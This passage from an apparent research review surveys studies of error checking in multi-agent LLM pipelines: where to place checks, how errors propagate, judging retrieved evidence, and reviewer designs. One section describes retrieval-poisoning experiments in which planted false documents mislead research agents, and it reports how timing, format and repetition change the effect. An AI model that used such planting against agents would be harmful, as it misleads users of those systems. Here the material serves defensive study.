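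The end check could find a wrong number, but no agent was left to correct it, so its 2.3-point advantage over no check is probably chance too. In Singh and Pawar's first experiment, the number match still found 67.1% of the alterations in the final output, although they argue that the information needed for verification no longer exists by then. An end check that sent the report back for repair might have removed many of these alterations. The comparison between early and end checks doesn't isolate the effect of timing, because only the early checks allowed errors to be corrected.

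The checks also had the correct answers. A deployed check would first have to find Northmere's cost of sales in the filing, since an analyst who already knew the figure would not need an agent to find it. In some fields, fixed rules can partly replace known answers. *Maat* (2026) places deterministic checks at hand-offs to catch outputs that break a price, tax or payout rule. Such a check could reject an insurance payment above the contract's limit, but it would not detect that an agent had copied last year's costs.

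Without answers, detection depends heavily on the model. When Singh and Pawar gave the Researcher's altered output to four other models, the models caught between 51.4% (Llama 3 70B) and 87.0% (Qwen3.5-397B) of the alterations. They caught 71% to 98% of altered percentages but only 49% to 86% of altered dollar amounts, because a large company's costs could plausibly be 15% higher. These rates do not include false alarms, which would take up a reviewer's time.

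Singh and Pawar calculate an escape probability for each hand-off by subtracting the share of alterations caught from 100%. They divide by all 346 alterations each time, including those no longer in the text. The last column below gives a rough correction, assuming every number a check caught was still in the text.

| Hand-off check | Altered numbers still present | Caught, as a share of all 346 | Escape probability in the paper | Escape probability for numbers still present |
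|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the Researcher | 96.8% | 75.4% | 24.6% | about 22% |
| After the Analyst | 70.2% | 51.7% | 48.3% | about 26% |
| After the Writer | 24.6% | 10.7% | 89.3% | about 57% |

On this estimate, the check after the Analyst found nearly as large a share of the errors that reached it as the check after the Researcher did. Detection became much worse only after the numbers had been written into prose.

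Singh and Pawar also multiply their three escape probabilities (0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893) to predict that about 10.6% of errors would pass every check, but 23.1% did. The formula assumes that a number missed by one check has the usual chance of being caught by the next. On that assumption, the last two checks would catch 57% of what the first missed, but they caught only about 6%. All three used the same matching rule, so a number in a format the rule could not parse might pass every time. Adding a different kind of check would probably have caught more errors.

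The later checks may still have helped correct errors. The first check caught 75.4% of the altered numbers, but 70.2% of all altered numbers still appeared in the Analyst's output. That share was 22 points lower than in the pipeline without checks, and the difference grew to 41 points after the Writer and 44.5 points at the end. About half of the benefit therefore appeared after the second check, which mostly caught the same numbers again. Perhaps agents were more likely to act on a correction the second time they received it. Singh and Pawar say that the first check is worth more than the other two combined, but they did not test it alone.

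Most of the models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, were already old in 2026, and the alterations were large. Northmere's $389 million is about 6% below the correct figure, which is a smaller change than the experiment made to any dollar amount. A model judge would probably miss errors of that size more often.

### Sherlock

In *Sherlock*, Ro, Qiu and colleagues (2025) reached a different conclusion about where to check first. The researchers, at Microsoft and the University of Texas at Austin, built a system that decides which steps of a workflow to verify. Checking every step would be slow and expensive, since a single verifier could increase a step's cost up to 53 times and its running time up to 29 times.

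They planted three types of fault, in proportions based on an earlier analysis of failed multi-agent runs:

| Fault | What the researchers changed | Share of faults |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural deviation | The step's instructions | 28.63% |
| Context loss | Some or all of the history the step received | 18.68% |
| Execution fault | The step's output, which they replaced with a faulty one | 52.69% |

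A step's vulnerability score is the average change in final accuracy after faults were planted at that step and all later steps were rerun. If a workflow normally gets 80% of tasks right but only 50% after faults at its second step, that step scores 30 points.

The tests covered more than 100 workflow graphs and 15,000 recorded runs on reasoning, mathematics and programming tasks. Faults at the last step did the most harm, followed by faults at the first. Later steps could often correct a fault in the middle, but no later step could correct a fault in the last one. Among the middle steps, those that combined many inputs were more vulnerable, while the number of steps that used a step's output made little difference.

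Ro and colleagues' rule is therefore to check the last step, then the first, then the remaining steps in order of how many inputs they combine, until the budget runs out. With the same budget, this order gave higher accuracy than random or evenly spaced checks.

The last step scores high partly because more than half of the faults replaced a step's output, and the last step's output is the final answer. The score also measures only how much harm an error does if it occurs. A step that rarely goes wrong may not be the best place for the first check, even if its errors are serious.

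Sherlock doesn't always wait for a check to finish. It starts the next steps while the verifier works in the background. If the verifier leaves the output essentially unchanged, the system keeps the new work. If the verifier changes it, the system returns to that step and repeats everything that depended on it. The expected waste is

(1 − *m*) × the cost of the work done while waiting,

where *m* is the chance that the verifier agrees with the original output. If *m* is 0.8 and the agent completes three equally expensive steps while it waits, it wastes 0.6 of a step on average. Irreversible actions, such as payments, should still wait for the check.

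Sherlock decides whether an output has meaningfully changed by measuring how many words the old and new versions share. This worked fairly well for instruction-following and tool use but was no better than chance for mathematics and code, so the system repeats the later steps after any revision to a mathematics or code task.

Sherlock improved accuracy by 18.3% on average compared with no verification. Running ahead reduced the average time to a fully verified result by 48.7% on programming tasks, 30.6% on mathematics and 21.9% on general reasoning. The system also learned which of several verifiers to use at each step, so the accuracy gain is not due to placement alone. One verifier used a 70-billion-parameter model to help revise the work of an 8-billion-parameter model, so part of the gain may come from the larger model's ability. The models were small and are now old.

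### Why the two studies favour different places

Singh and Pawar planted every error after the first agent had finished and then varied the position of the check, so all the planted errors were already present at the first hand-off. Ro and colleagues planted errors at every step, including the last, where only a final check can catch them. A final check can examine errors from every step, though an early check can catch the early ones sooner.

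In Singh and Pawar's experiment, GPT-4o found 72.0% of the altered numbers after the first agent and 50.9% at the end. For a rough estimate, suppose that a final check would also find 50.9% of errors that arise later, and that errors found by either check can be repaired. A single check after the first agent would then remove more errors than a single final check only if more than about 71% of all errors came from the first agent (0.509 / 0.720 ≈ 0.71). The threshold is higher if later errors are easier to detect because fewer steps have disguised them. In the failed runs that Wang and colleagues traced, errors often entered early, but not necessarily at the first step.

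The studies also measured different things. Singh and Pawar measured whether a wrong number stayed in the text. Ro and colleagues measured whether the final answer was right, which it can be even if an intermediate error remains. Their verifiers could also revise the last output, which the end check in the financial pipeline could not do. An early check may also save time, as in Zhou and colleagues' user-time model, because the agent has less work to repeat.

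Another difference is whether later steps can recover the lost information. Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Re-derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault*. Their pipeline solves mathematics problems in four steps: extract the facts, set up the calculation, compute the answer, and format it. They always planted the same kind of error at the first step and varied how many of the later steps could see the original problem.

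Qwen3-14B kept only 37% of its fault-free accuracy when none of the three later steps received the problem, and 69% when all three did. Two other models rose from 29% and 23% to 71% each. On the fourth, Llama 3.1 8B, the planted error did not detectably reduce accuracy even when the later steps did not receive the problem. Nearly all of the improvement came from giving the problem to the first step after the error. As a control, Bu and colleagues replaced every word of the problem with a blank. Qwen3-14B then kept only 22%, so the recovery came from the problem's content rather than from the longer prompt.

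Bu and colleagues also added an inspector, an agent that reviews the work. Accuracy was 36 to 61 percentage points higher when the inspector could see the problem than when it could not. On the two Qwen models, the inspector without the problem changed no results. When the pipeline contained no planted error, that inspector lowered accuracy by 19 points on Phi-4 and 13 on Llama. This comparison was exploratory, and all the models were small and had extended reasoning turned off, but the difference is very large. Singh and Pawar's Reviewer had no access to the filings either, so its failure to stop errors is weak evidence about a final reviewer who can open them.

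The financial pipeline may also be harsher than most real ones, because it limits each agent to the previous agent's output. Singh and Pawar describe it as the architecture used in practice, but according to Bu and colleagues, no widely used framework imposes this limit by default. Sharing the full message history brought no clear gain when the error was at the first step, because the history contained the error, so agents need the original problem or source.

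Removing the hand-offs is sometimes the better option. Without any planted error, Qwen3-14B solved 57% of the problems when the work was split into four steps and 83% in a single call. The single call also did better on two of the other three models.

An agent can also recover if other agents have good information. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested six ways of organising several agents to answer questions that draw on more than one document. Giving false information to all the agents lowered accuracy by 16 to 27 percentage points on average, depending on the model, while giving it to only one agent lowered accuracy by about 2 to 4 points. In a pipeline like Singh and Pawar's, an error in the first step passes to every later agent, and none of them has other information to check it against.

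Studies of a single model's reasoning also disagree about whether earlier or later errors do more harm. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) found that accuracy dropped substantially when the first step was wrong. In *Not All Errors Are Created Equal* (2025), a wrong number at the last of four steps lowered accuracy on school mathematics by 51.69%, compared with 14.64% at the second.

*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) found the opposite pattern, with 33.5% of early errors leading to a wrong answer, compared with 27.4% of errors in the middle of the reasoning and 22.5% of late ones. When three or four steps remained, late errors were the most likely to lead to a wrong answer (29.4% early, 23.1% middle and 30.6% late), mainly because the late cases included more of the hard tasks. Task difficulty had a larger effect than position, which may explain some of the disagreement between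 studies that use different tasks.

### An experiment that could settle the question

A better test would use one pipeline, one set of tasks and one kind of error. For questions like the one about Northmere, researchers could put last year's figure into the output of each of four steps in turn. Later steps would be able to reopen the filing in half of the runs. Researchers would test each version with no check, with a check after the first step, with a check before release, and with both checks. That makes 32 combinations, plus runs without a planted error to count false alarms and any correct work that a check spoils.

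Every checker would have the filing but no answer key, and every check could send the work back for one repair. The researchers would measure final accuracy and total time.

If later steps transform early errors and make them hard to recognise, the final check should still miss many of them under these conditions. If the final check in the financial pipeline failed mainly because it could not send work back, it should now do almost as well as the early check. If access to sources matters most, reopening the filing should reduce the harm from early errors even without a check. Bu and colleagues have tested this last possibility, but only for errors at the first step.

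The researchers would also need to record where errors arise in ordinary runs. The value of a check depends roughly on

how often an error reaches it × the chance of catching it × the chance of repairing it × the harm it would otherwise do.

Singh and Pawar's experiments are mainly about catching and repairing errors, while Ro and colleagues' vulnerability score is about the harm that errors cause. Neither study measures how often errors occur naturally at each step.

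### When a run contains several errors

Most of these experiments plant one error in an otherwise sound run, but real runs often contain several, so a check that catches most errors can still leave many results wrong. In the financial pipeline, 16% of the altered numbers got past the hand-off checks, but 31% of the reports contained at least one because each report had started with two or three.

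Errors can also cause other errors. In *EDGE*, Hou, Pitre and colleagues (2026) studied two public collections of agent traces in which a failed run can have several labelled errors. They looked for pairs of error types in which one usually came first and made the other more likely. After removing links that other links could explain, they found 13 candidate links in one collection and 23 in the other.

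Two types of error can occur together without one causing the other, so Hou and colleagues tested the links between types by removing errors instead of planting them. A language model rewrote the step that contained the earlier error, and the agent continued reasoning from there. One model judge confirmed that the earlier error was gone, and another checked whether the later one remained. If repairing the first type of error often removed the second, the researchers kept the link.

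In one confirmed link, a mismatch between an agent's reasoning and its action leads the agent to stop too soon. A reviewer at the end would see that the agent had stopped early and might tell it to continue, which would leave the earlier mistake in place. A reviewer who traces the problem back may be able to fix both at once. But some errors in the same run are unrelated. If the Northmere agent both planned to find the wrong kind of cost and read the wrong column, correcting the column would still give the wrong kind of cost.

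The step that looks worst may also have inherited its error from an earlier step. Yu and colleagues disabled one agent's function in a workflow, then tried to identify that agent. They found it 43% of the time by choosing the agent whose output had changed most, and 77% of the time with their own method, which subtracts the changes an agent inherits from earlier ones. In a related test, they could restore only one agent's instructions. Using their method to choose that agent raised accuracy from 17% to 31%, close to the undamaged system's 32%.

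Hou and colleagues also used their links to help models find errors. A model first listed the errors it could see in a trace, then looked for others that those errors tend to cause. On one set of general-assistant tasks, this raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 score for identifying error types from 33.5 to 42.1. Most other models also improved, but Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 37.1 to 30.3. Random links usually helped less, and gains remained on traces the researchers had not used to build the links.

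Finding exactly where an error occurred was much harder. In the main comparison, the best model using this method correctly identified both the type and location of an error only about 15% of the time on general-assistant tasks and 2% on software tasks. The links can therefore suggest what other errors a reviewer should look for, but they are a weak guide to where those errors are.

Hou and colleagues have not tested whether repairs based on these links improve completed tasks, and their evidence relies on model judges. They also kept all tool results fixed when they reran an agent's reasoning, so the rerun used the old search results even if a repair would have led the agent to search for something else. The method therefore misses errors that spread through retrieval, such as a wrong year in a search query that brings back the wrong filing.

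## Tests of whether newly retrieved data can be trusted as a check

When an agent searches again to check its own answer, the results may not be independent evidence. In Mishra and colleagues' formal description, an agent writes each query from its working memory, which by then contains the answer under test. A search for "Northmere cost of sales $412 million" will tend to favour pages with that number. The agent may also find a copy of its first source, or read support into a page that covers the right subject but gives no figure.

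It is uncertain how strongly an earlier answer steers a search. Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026), in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, gave two search agents 100 difficult questions, sometimes with a suggested answer already in the conversation. With a correct suggestion, the agent built on the model Qwen3.5 found 58% of the pages containing the answer, up from 50%, and the one built on Nemotron found 35%, up from 25%. A wrong suggestion did not detectably change which pages the agents found, but it raised the share of their answers that matched the suggestion from 2% to 10% for Qwen3.5 and from 3% to 21% for Nemotron. A wrong suggestion may therefore affect how agents use pages more than how they find them.

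### How much a second page is worth

Suppose a claim has a 70% chance of being right. A page on the subject agrees with the claim 90% of the time if the claim is right and 20% of the time if it is wrong. Among 100 such claims, pages agree with 63 of the 70 that are right and 6 of the 30 that are wrong. Of the 69 claims that a page agrees with, 63 are right, or about 91%.

A second page based on separate information would agree with about 57 of those 63 right claims and about 1 of the 6 wrong ones, which raises the chance that a claim both pages support is right to about 98%. A copy of the first page agrees whenever the first page does, so it doesn't change the chance.

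| New evidence | Chance that the claim is right |
|---|---|
| None | 70% |
| One agreeing page | 91% |
| Two independent agreeing pages | 98% |
| One agreeing page and a copy of it | 91% |
| A page that would agree either way | 70% |
| One contradicting page | 23% |

An agent may not know whether the second page is a copy. If there is a 50% chance that it is, its agreement raises the probability that the claim is correct from 91% to about 94%. A leading query also weakens the evidence. If it returns pages that agree with 60% of wrong claims instead of 20%, one agreeing page raises the probability from 70% to only about 78%.

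In this example, a contradicting page lowers the probability that the claim is right from 70% to 23%, because pages rarely contradict a correct claim. That drop would justify changing the answer, but only if the page is current. A site that still shows Northmere's 2024 figure would almost always contradict a correct 2025 figure, so its contradiction is no reason to doubt the $412 million.

### Six questions before a page counts as evidence

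The value of a page depends on six questions, and each has a method that can fail.

| Question | Method | Known failure | What can settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the source what it claims to be? | Open the address and compare it with the publisher's official one | A real page can imitate the look of an authority | Code for the address, a person for an unfamiliar publisher |
| Is it current for the date in question? | Compare the reporting period with the one in the claim | A page can carry a new date above an old figure | Code if the period has a label, otherwise a model |
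| Does the passage entail or contradict the claim? | Set the exact passage beside the claim | A page on the right topic gets credit for a claim it does not contain | Code for an exact number, a model for meaning, a person for close cases |
| Is it independent of the first source? | Compare wording, names and stated origins | Reworded copies share few phrases | Code for near-identical text, a model for some rewrites, a person for who collected the data |
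| Has somebody altered or planted it? | Compare it with a trusted copy and look for outside confirmation | There may be no trusted copy | Code for a changed file, a model or person for a false one |
| Did the agent look for contrary evidence? | Search for other answers and read the trace | The agent finds a contrary page but does not open it | Code for whether it opened the page, a person for whether the search was serious |

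### Whether the page supports the claim

*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes citations to pages that do not exist from citations to real pages that do not support the claim. Code can detect a missing page by trying to open it, but checking whether a real page supports the claim requires reading it.

*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested the citations in research reports by 14 models. A program extracted each sentence with its cited address and opened the page, and a model then judged whether the page supported the sentence. For the eleven commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of pages were on the right topic, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the sentences. A reader who clicks a few links and sees relevant pages could easily trust such a report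 too much.

More searching made this worse. Onweller and colleagues gave two models different limits on the number of tool calls, and the share of supported sentences fell as the limit rose:

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

More than 92% of the links still worked at every limit. Onweller and colleagues suggest that models confuse facts from different pages when they have too many to combine. Longer research may also produce more specific claims, which are harder to support.

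The absolute rates depend on how strictly a study judges support. If a citation came at the end of a passage, Onweller and colleagues applied it to every uncited sentence before it, including some the model may not have meant it to support. They also counted a claim as unsupported if the judge was uncertain. An earlier benchmark, described in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, put citation accuracy between 78% and 94% for two commercial systems. The decline within each model is more informative than any single percentage because the method stayed the same.

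*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) traced where such errors start in three open research systems. In one of them, Nvidia's AI-Q, one agent extracts passages from individual pages, another combines material into notes, and a third writes the report. Errors, which included missing citations as well as false statements, appeared in 3.8% of the extracted passages and 70.8% of the sampled sentences in the notes.

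Hirsch and colleagues then gave the report writer the extracted passages instead of the notes. On 50 tasks, the share of sentences supported by their citations rose from 64.5% to 69.7%. Each figure has a standard error of about 4 points, so the gain could be chance, though it is in the direction expected from the error rates. It is better to check the original passage than a summary, as in the financial pipeline, where wrong numbers became harder to detect after an agent turned them into prose.

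The tracing method relied on a model judge, whose labels matched those of human annotators on 76% of 50 sentences. That is good enough to compare agents with very different error rates, but not to settle individual cases.

### Outdated pages

An outdated page may have been correct when it was written, so its reputation and style don't show that it is out of date. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (2026), a model answered 100 questions from stored facts. For 74 of them, the store contained both the latest value and an older one. The model answered 19 of the 74 correctly when it received 64 tokens (words or parts of words) of retrieved text, but only 9 when it received 512. Both values were present each time, so the additional text seems to have made it harder to choose between them.

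Code can often help by comparing dates before the model sees the text, but it shouldn't always keep the newest page, because the question may concern an earlier period. If Northmere corrects its 2025 accounts in its 2026 filing, an analyst who wants the best estimate needs the corrected figure, while one who wants to know what investors saw in 2025 needs the original. Somebody therefore has to specify, before the search begins, which date matters.

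### Copies that look like confirmation

Newspapers often print the same agency story, so several articles may contain the work of one reporter. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) searched 200,000 English news articles and found a near-copy at another outlet for 18.9% of them. This is probably an underestimate because the sample was only about 28% of a larger collection, and many copies would have been in the rest.

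The next test examined whether models count copies as separate confirmations. Four models judged 80 false claims about invented people, so the models could not rely on what they had learned in training. The table shows how often each model accepted the claims.

| Model | One report | Three identical reports | Three identical reports, with a note that they are one source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 6% | 71% | 74% |
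| phi4 | 21% | 90% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% |

The two small models, Llama 3.2 and phi4, were far more likely to accept a claim after seeing copies, and the note made no significant difference. The increases for the Gemini models could be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro used the note but overcorrected, and its acceptance rate fell below the roughly 64% expected if it had ignored the duplicates. When the three reports were worded differently, it accepted every claim, and a note that they were rewrites of one story lowered this only to 36%.

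Detection software has a similar weakness. A program that compares wording found 92% of lightly edited reprints but none of the 600 versions reworded by three language models. Metales and colleagues therefore also compared names, because independent reports usually mention people, places or organisations that an earlier article left out, and rewrites usually do not. This test separated reworded copies from independent reports almost perfectly in their sample, but it recognised only 17% of naturally occurring articles drawing on the same source, so a person may still have to find out who collected the information.

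There may be no independent source for Northmere's costs, because every data site ultimately relies on the firm's accounts. Ten such sites have the same problem as nine voting agents that all read one outdated page, and checking them is less useful than rereading the filing. Rereading can catch a misread column, but not an error in the accounts themselves.

### False and planted pages

Shah and Ozgur (2026), in *Synthetic Web*, built four imaginary webs with 15,476 articles in total and placed one convincing false article at the top of an agent's first search results. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2%, although the true articles were still available and it could keep searching. It made about as many tool calls with the false article (6.61 on average) as without it (6.45). People who used the same search tool scored 98% without the false article and 93% with it. The human sample was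 small and came from only one of the webs, but the results suggest that the evidence was enough to find the right answer.

A checker could have used clues to identify false claims. Several articles supported each true claim, while a false claim usually appeared in only one article and often cited a study that no other article mentioned.

Models newer than GPT-5 have the same problem. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested three models in two open research agents, DeerFlow and WebThinker. They added false documents to the search results for 100 tasks and counted the reports that adopted the false conclusion as their own. The share rose from zero with no false documents to 54.7% with one, and peaked at 61.0% with three.

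Reports adopted the false documents' conclusion in 61.0% of cases when the documents resembled research papers and in 37.5% when they resembled social media posts. Attributing the papers to low-authority institutions instead of high-authority ones reduced adoption from 61.0% to 46.2%. Since anyone can copy the format of a paper or invent an institute, a checker should confirm that the publisher and the study exist before giving them any weight. Position in the search results had little effect, so checking only the top result would not be enough.

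Timing had a larger effect. The agents adopted the false conclusion in 40.5% of reports when the documents were present before research began, 44.2% when they arrived during research, and 85.5% when they arrived just before the agent wrote its report. Zhu and colleagues suggest that later research gives an agent a chance to challenge or displace an early falsehood. A self-check may be especially vulnerable to false documents because it usually gathers its evidence after the first draft, when little further research will follow.

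Models can recognise many such documents when that is their only task. The researchers kept only documents that five models with search access had each classified as misleading, so the result does not show how reliable such a detector would be. It still suggests that a separate check at admission could catch falsehoods that an agent misses while it is also planning and writing.

The effect of repetition varied between studies. In *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026), acceptance rose from 88.1% with one fabricated document among ten results to at least 98.0% with five or more. Zhu and colleagues found an increase from 27% with one false document to 54% with three for Google's Gemini Deep Research, but little change after the first document for the other agents they tested. A low limit on the number of suspicious pages would therefore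 be a poor defence, because one page can be enough to mislead an agent.

These experiments measure what happens after an agent encounters a false page, which may be uncommon in ordinary use. *SafeSearch* (2025) compared an agent's answers to 1,000 yes-or-no questions with and without Google Search. Search changed 46 answers. Most changes made the agent more inclined to accept a risky treatment, often because it had found unreliable pages such as personal blogs.

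Code can detect tampering by comparing a page with a trusted copy and flagging any difference. If no trusted copy exists, a reviewer can check whether the cited studies are real and whether an independent source reports the same result. Instructions to the agent are also a warning sign, because they serve no purpose in a source of evidence.

### When new evidence conflicts with an earlier answer

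*From Evidence to Judgment* (2025) lists several relationships between sources that can look like conflict. The sources may complement each other, express different opinions, or differ because one is outdated or false. An agent that treats all of these cases as a choice between two answers will sometimes replace a correct figure, as the Northmere agent did, and sometimes keep a wrong one despite good evidence.

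Pagadala and colleagues studied the second of these failures in a controlled test. They recorded the wrong answers that four open models gave to difficult questions without documents. They then gave each model passages that contained the correct answer, with or without its own earlier answer in the conversation. Including the earlier answer as a confident statement lowered Nemotron's accuracy from 73.2% to 57.2%. The other three models lost at most 2 points, so keeping a wrong answer against clear evidence is not a general weakness of language models.

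Accuracy fell more when a user insisted on the wrong answer and asked for confirmation, dropping 32.9 points for Nemotron and 12.6 points for gpt-oss. The gpt-oss model declined to answer more often than it agreed with the user. An analyst who asks an agent to "confirm" a figure may therefore get a less reliable check than one who asks what the figure is.

Models repeated an earlier error more often when the retrieved passages were on topic but lacked the answer. With such passages and a confident earlier statement in the conversation, 82% of the answers that the four models gave repeated that statement. Gemma declined to answer in 383 cases when it saw only such passages. When its earlier wrong answer was also in view, it repeated that answer in 160 of those cases, although the passages did not support it.

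Agents can also fail to use the right page after a search finds it. In a smaller test with 25 or 26 questions per agent, Pagadala and colleagues put a page with the correct answer first in the search results, but the agents opened a decisive source in only 36% to 46% of runs. Giving the agents the decisive passage instead of an irrelevant one raised accuracy by 51 points for Qwen3.5 and 22 points for Nemotron. Even with the decisive passage, Nemotron kept searching until it reached its limit and gave no answer in 19 of 51 runs. To check whether an agent considered contrary evidence, a reviewer should therefore look at which pages it opened, because a list of search results does not show this.

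A simple rule for choosing between the model's answer and retrieved text is unlikely to work. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) cites an earlier experiment with a commercial search engine in which the model was right in 47.4% of its conflicts with retrieved text. Always keeping the model's answer would have been wrong in slightly more than half of those conflicts, and always replacing it would have discarded a correct answer in nearly half. The model was answering from what it remembered from training, so an answer taken from an official filing should deserve more trust.

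Readers may never learn that the retrieved evidence conflicted. *BlindToChange* (2026) describes a study in which models given contradictory Wikipedia passages rarely reported the contradiction. A reviewer who sees only the final text would then have no reason to investigate.

### Filtering evidence before use

Shah and Ozgur summarise three methods that researchers developed from 2023 to improve on fixed, one-off retrieval. FLARE determines when to search and what to search for during writing. Self-RAG trains a model to retrieve text when needed and to assess its own output. CRAG (corrective retrieval-augmented generation) adds a step that responds to poor search results. These methods deal mainly with missing or irrelevant text, but a planted page is usually relevant. Shah and Ozgur note that such safeguards are largely untested against false articles at the top of search results.

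Asking a model to rate each page's trustworthiness has had little effect so far. In a preliminary test in *ConflictScore* (2026), this raised a small model's score on questions about common misconceptions from 85.03 to 85.19, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Removing copies worked much better. Metales and colleagues inserted claims into 15,084 real news articles and tested a filter that showed a model only one report from each group of copies. Without the filter, phi4 accepted 57% to 67% of the false claims. With it, phi4 accepted 9% when the reports were plain copies, 14% when they were rewrites, and 34% when the rewrites also contained invented details. The filter lowered phi4's acceptance of true claims by only 2.4 points, but lowered Llama 3.2's by 10. It would not detect separate outlets that coordinate a false story without copying each other.

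Zhu and colleagues tried two defences against false documents in DeerFlow. One was an instruction to treat retrieved information as unverified until independent or primary sources confirmed it. The other was a second agent that searched again and checked the finished report claim by claim.

| Defence | Reports that adopted the false conclusion, across three models |
|---|---|
| None | 60–76% |
| Instruction to verify | 37–57% |
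| Second agent checks the finished report | 20–58% |
| Both | 15–62% |

The second agent had a separate context, but it used the same underlying model and searched the same pool of documents, including the false ones. For one of the three models, using both defences left 62% of reports wrong, slightly more than using either defence alone.

### Records of where evidence came from

*CHARLIE* (Carneiro, Meirelles and colleagues, 2026) describes a forensic system that does not use the open web. The Forensic Institute of the Civil Police in Brazil's Federal District built it to extract data from the institute's own reports. The system runs on the institute's computers and sends nothing outside.

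CHARLIE breaks a request into one small question for each item of data in each document. Extracting six items, such as the date and type of collision, from 2,000 accident reports would take 12,000 questions. For each question, the system searches the reports for relevant passages and stores the answer in a table with a link to its source. If it finds no answer, it records the value as missing instead of guessing. A validation step looks for gaps and inconsistencies and can rerun the process. The system logs its searches and intermediate results, and analysts review all outputs before official use. The original report, not the table, remains the evidence.

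Restricting the system to internal documents keeps out planted web pages and protects confidential data, but it also prevents CHARLIE from finding an outside source that contradicts a report. If an investigator wrote down the wrong date, the table will contain that date and correctly link it to the mistaken report. Two reports from the same institute may also rely on the same witness or laboratory, so their agreement is not always independent confirmation.

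The system also has practical drawbacks. The institute has to maintain its own hardware and use models that it can run locally. The search step can miss a relevant passage and leave a value blank even though the information exists. Carneiro and colleagues evaluated the system through two case studies, on traffic accidents and the killing of women. They reported no error rates, so their account shows that police analysts can use such a system at scale, but not how accurate it is.

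*Grading the Narrators* (2026) borrows a method from Islamic scholarship, where experts judge a report about the Prophet by examining the chain of narrators who passed it on. Its system keeps a similar chain for each claim and lets one chain strengthen another only if they share no narrator, model family or original source. In eight control cases where corroboration should not count, such as when chains shared a source, the system correctly gave no credit. These tests show that the rules work when the chains are accurate, but not whether the system can discover a shared source that nobody recorded.

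Pagadala and colleagues recommend a more detailed trace for search agents, containing the queries, the documents in the results, the versions the agent opened, the exact passages it received, its reason for stopping and its final answer. If the trace also included the time of retrieval and the period each passage covers, a reviewer would have the source, time and passage for every admitted item. Such a record can prove that an agent opened a page, but someone still has to judge whether the agent understood it.

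### Where the reviewer should stand

The best point for review is probably just before new data overwrites an earlier answer. By then the agent has found the new evidence, but the old answer is still available and no later step depends on the change. The reviewer should see both versions and both sources. For Northmere, the comparison would look like this:

| | Current answer | Proposed replacement |
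|---|---|---|
| Figure | $412 million | $389 million |
| Source | Northmere's annual filing | Financial data site |
| Period | 2025 | 2024 |
| Passage | Cost of sales row, 2025 column | Cost of sales on the company's page |
| Origin of the figure | The firm's accounts | The previous year's filing |

An analyst could reject the replacement in seconds. With only the revised report, the analyst might not notice that anything had changed.

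This placement is inferred from indirect evidence, since none of these experiments compared a reviewer at this point with one who sees only the finished report. False documents did the most damage when they arrived shortly before writing, and a check of the finished report that used the same documents left many errors in place. The people in Shah and Ozgur's test could identify false articles when they had the competing sources, but they were answering questions themselves, not reviewing an agent's work.

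Code and models can do much of the preparation. Code can fill in the table and block a replacement when the periods do not match. A model can then judge whether each passage supports its figure, preferably without seeing the agent's argument for the change. *Evidence-Inference Reconstruction* (2026) similarly gives its final model call only the question and the retrieved source text, so mistakes in the agent's earlier reasoning cannot reach the answer directly. A false source can still make the answer wrong. A person is most useful when the sources conflict or a wrong choice would do serious harm.

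Reviewing only proposed changes, like reviewing only close votes, misses errors that a bad source appears to confirm. If the Northmere agent had first copied the 2024 column, the outdated data site would have matched it and the agent would not have proposed a change. A team should therefore also inspect a sample of the checks that found a match, starting with those where the new page may share an origin with the first source.

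## Comparisons of automatic reviewers: who checks, when, and with what information

After choosing where to put a checkpoint, a team must decide who reviews the work and what information the reviewer gets. In *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, researchers at Cornell University and Alibaba compared 17 review designs on seven coding models, including Qwen3.8-Max, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. A harness is the software that runs a model's tools and controls when the model may stop.

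The tasks came from two public benchmarks. Terminal-Bench contains command-line tasks, such as configuring a web server, and SWE-bench Verified contains real bugs from open-source software. The researchers chose about 30 tasks from each, ranging from easy to hard, and planned three runs of each task for every model and design. Automatic tests graded the results.

### Four layers of checking

The 17 designs belong to four layers, and in three of them the agent checks its own work. Initial instructions, given before the agent starts, are to run the finished work and fix any defects. Reminders arrive while the agent works, usually after it has edited a file. Some completion gates prompt the agent to inspect its changes or run a check, while others only report that the task is not complete.

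The fourth layer adds a critic, which starts with a fresh context, receives the task and can run its own tests in the agent's workspace, but cannot change the work.

Without added checking, the agents solved an average of 55.1% of Terminal-Bench tasks and 70.9% of SWE-bench tasks. The table gives the range of average gains in each layer, in percentage points, and the cost as a multiple of the unaided agent's cost.

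| Layer | Terminal-Bench gain | Terminal-Bench cost | SWE-bench gain | SWE-bench cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial instructions | +1.2 to +3.3 | 1.03–1.08 | −1.1 to +3.9 | 0.93–0.94 |
| Reminders | +3.5 to +5.4 | 0.90–1.12 | −0.3 to +3.6 | 0.85–0.89 |
| Completion gates | +0.7 to +6.0 | 1.60–1.76 if the gate rejects the work | −0.5 to +6.2 | 1.48–1.56 if the gate rejects the work |
| Separate critic | +5.9 to +9.5 | 1.13–1.25 | +3.9 to +6.6 | 1.00–1.04 |

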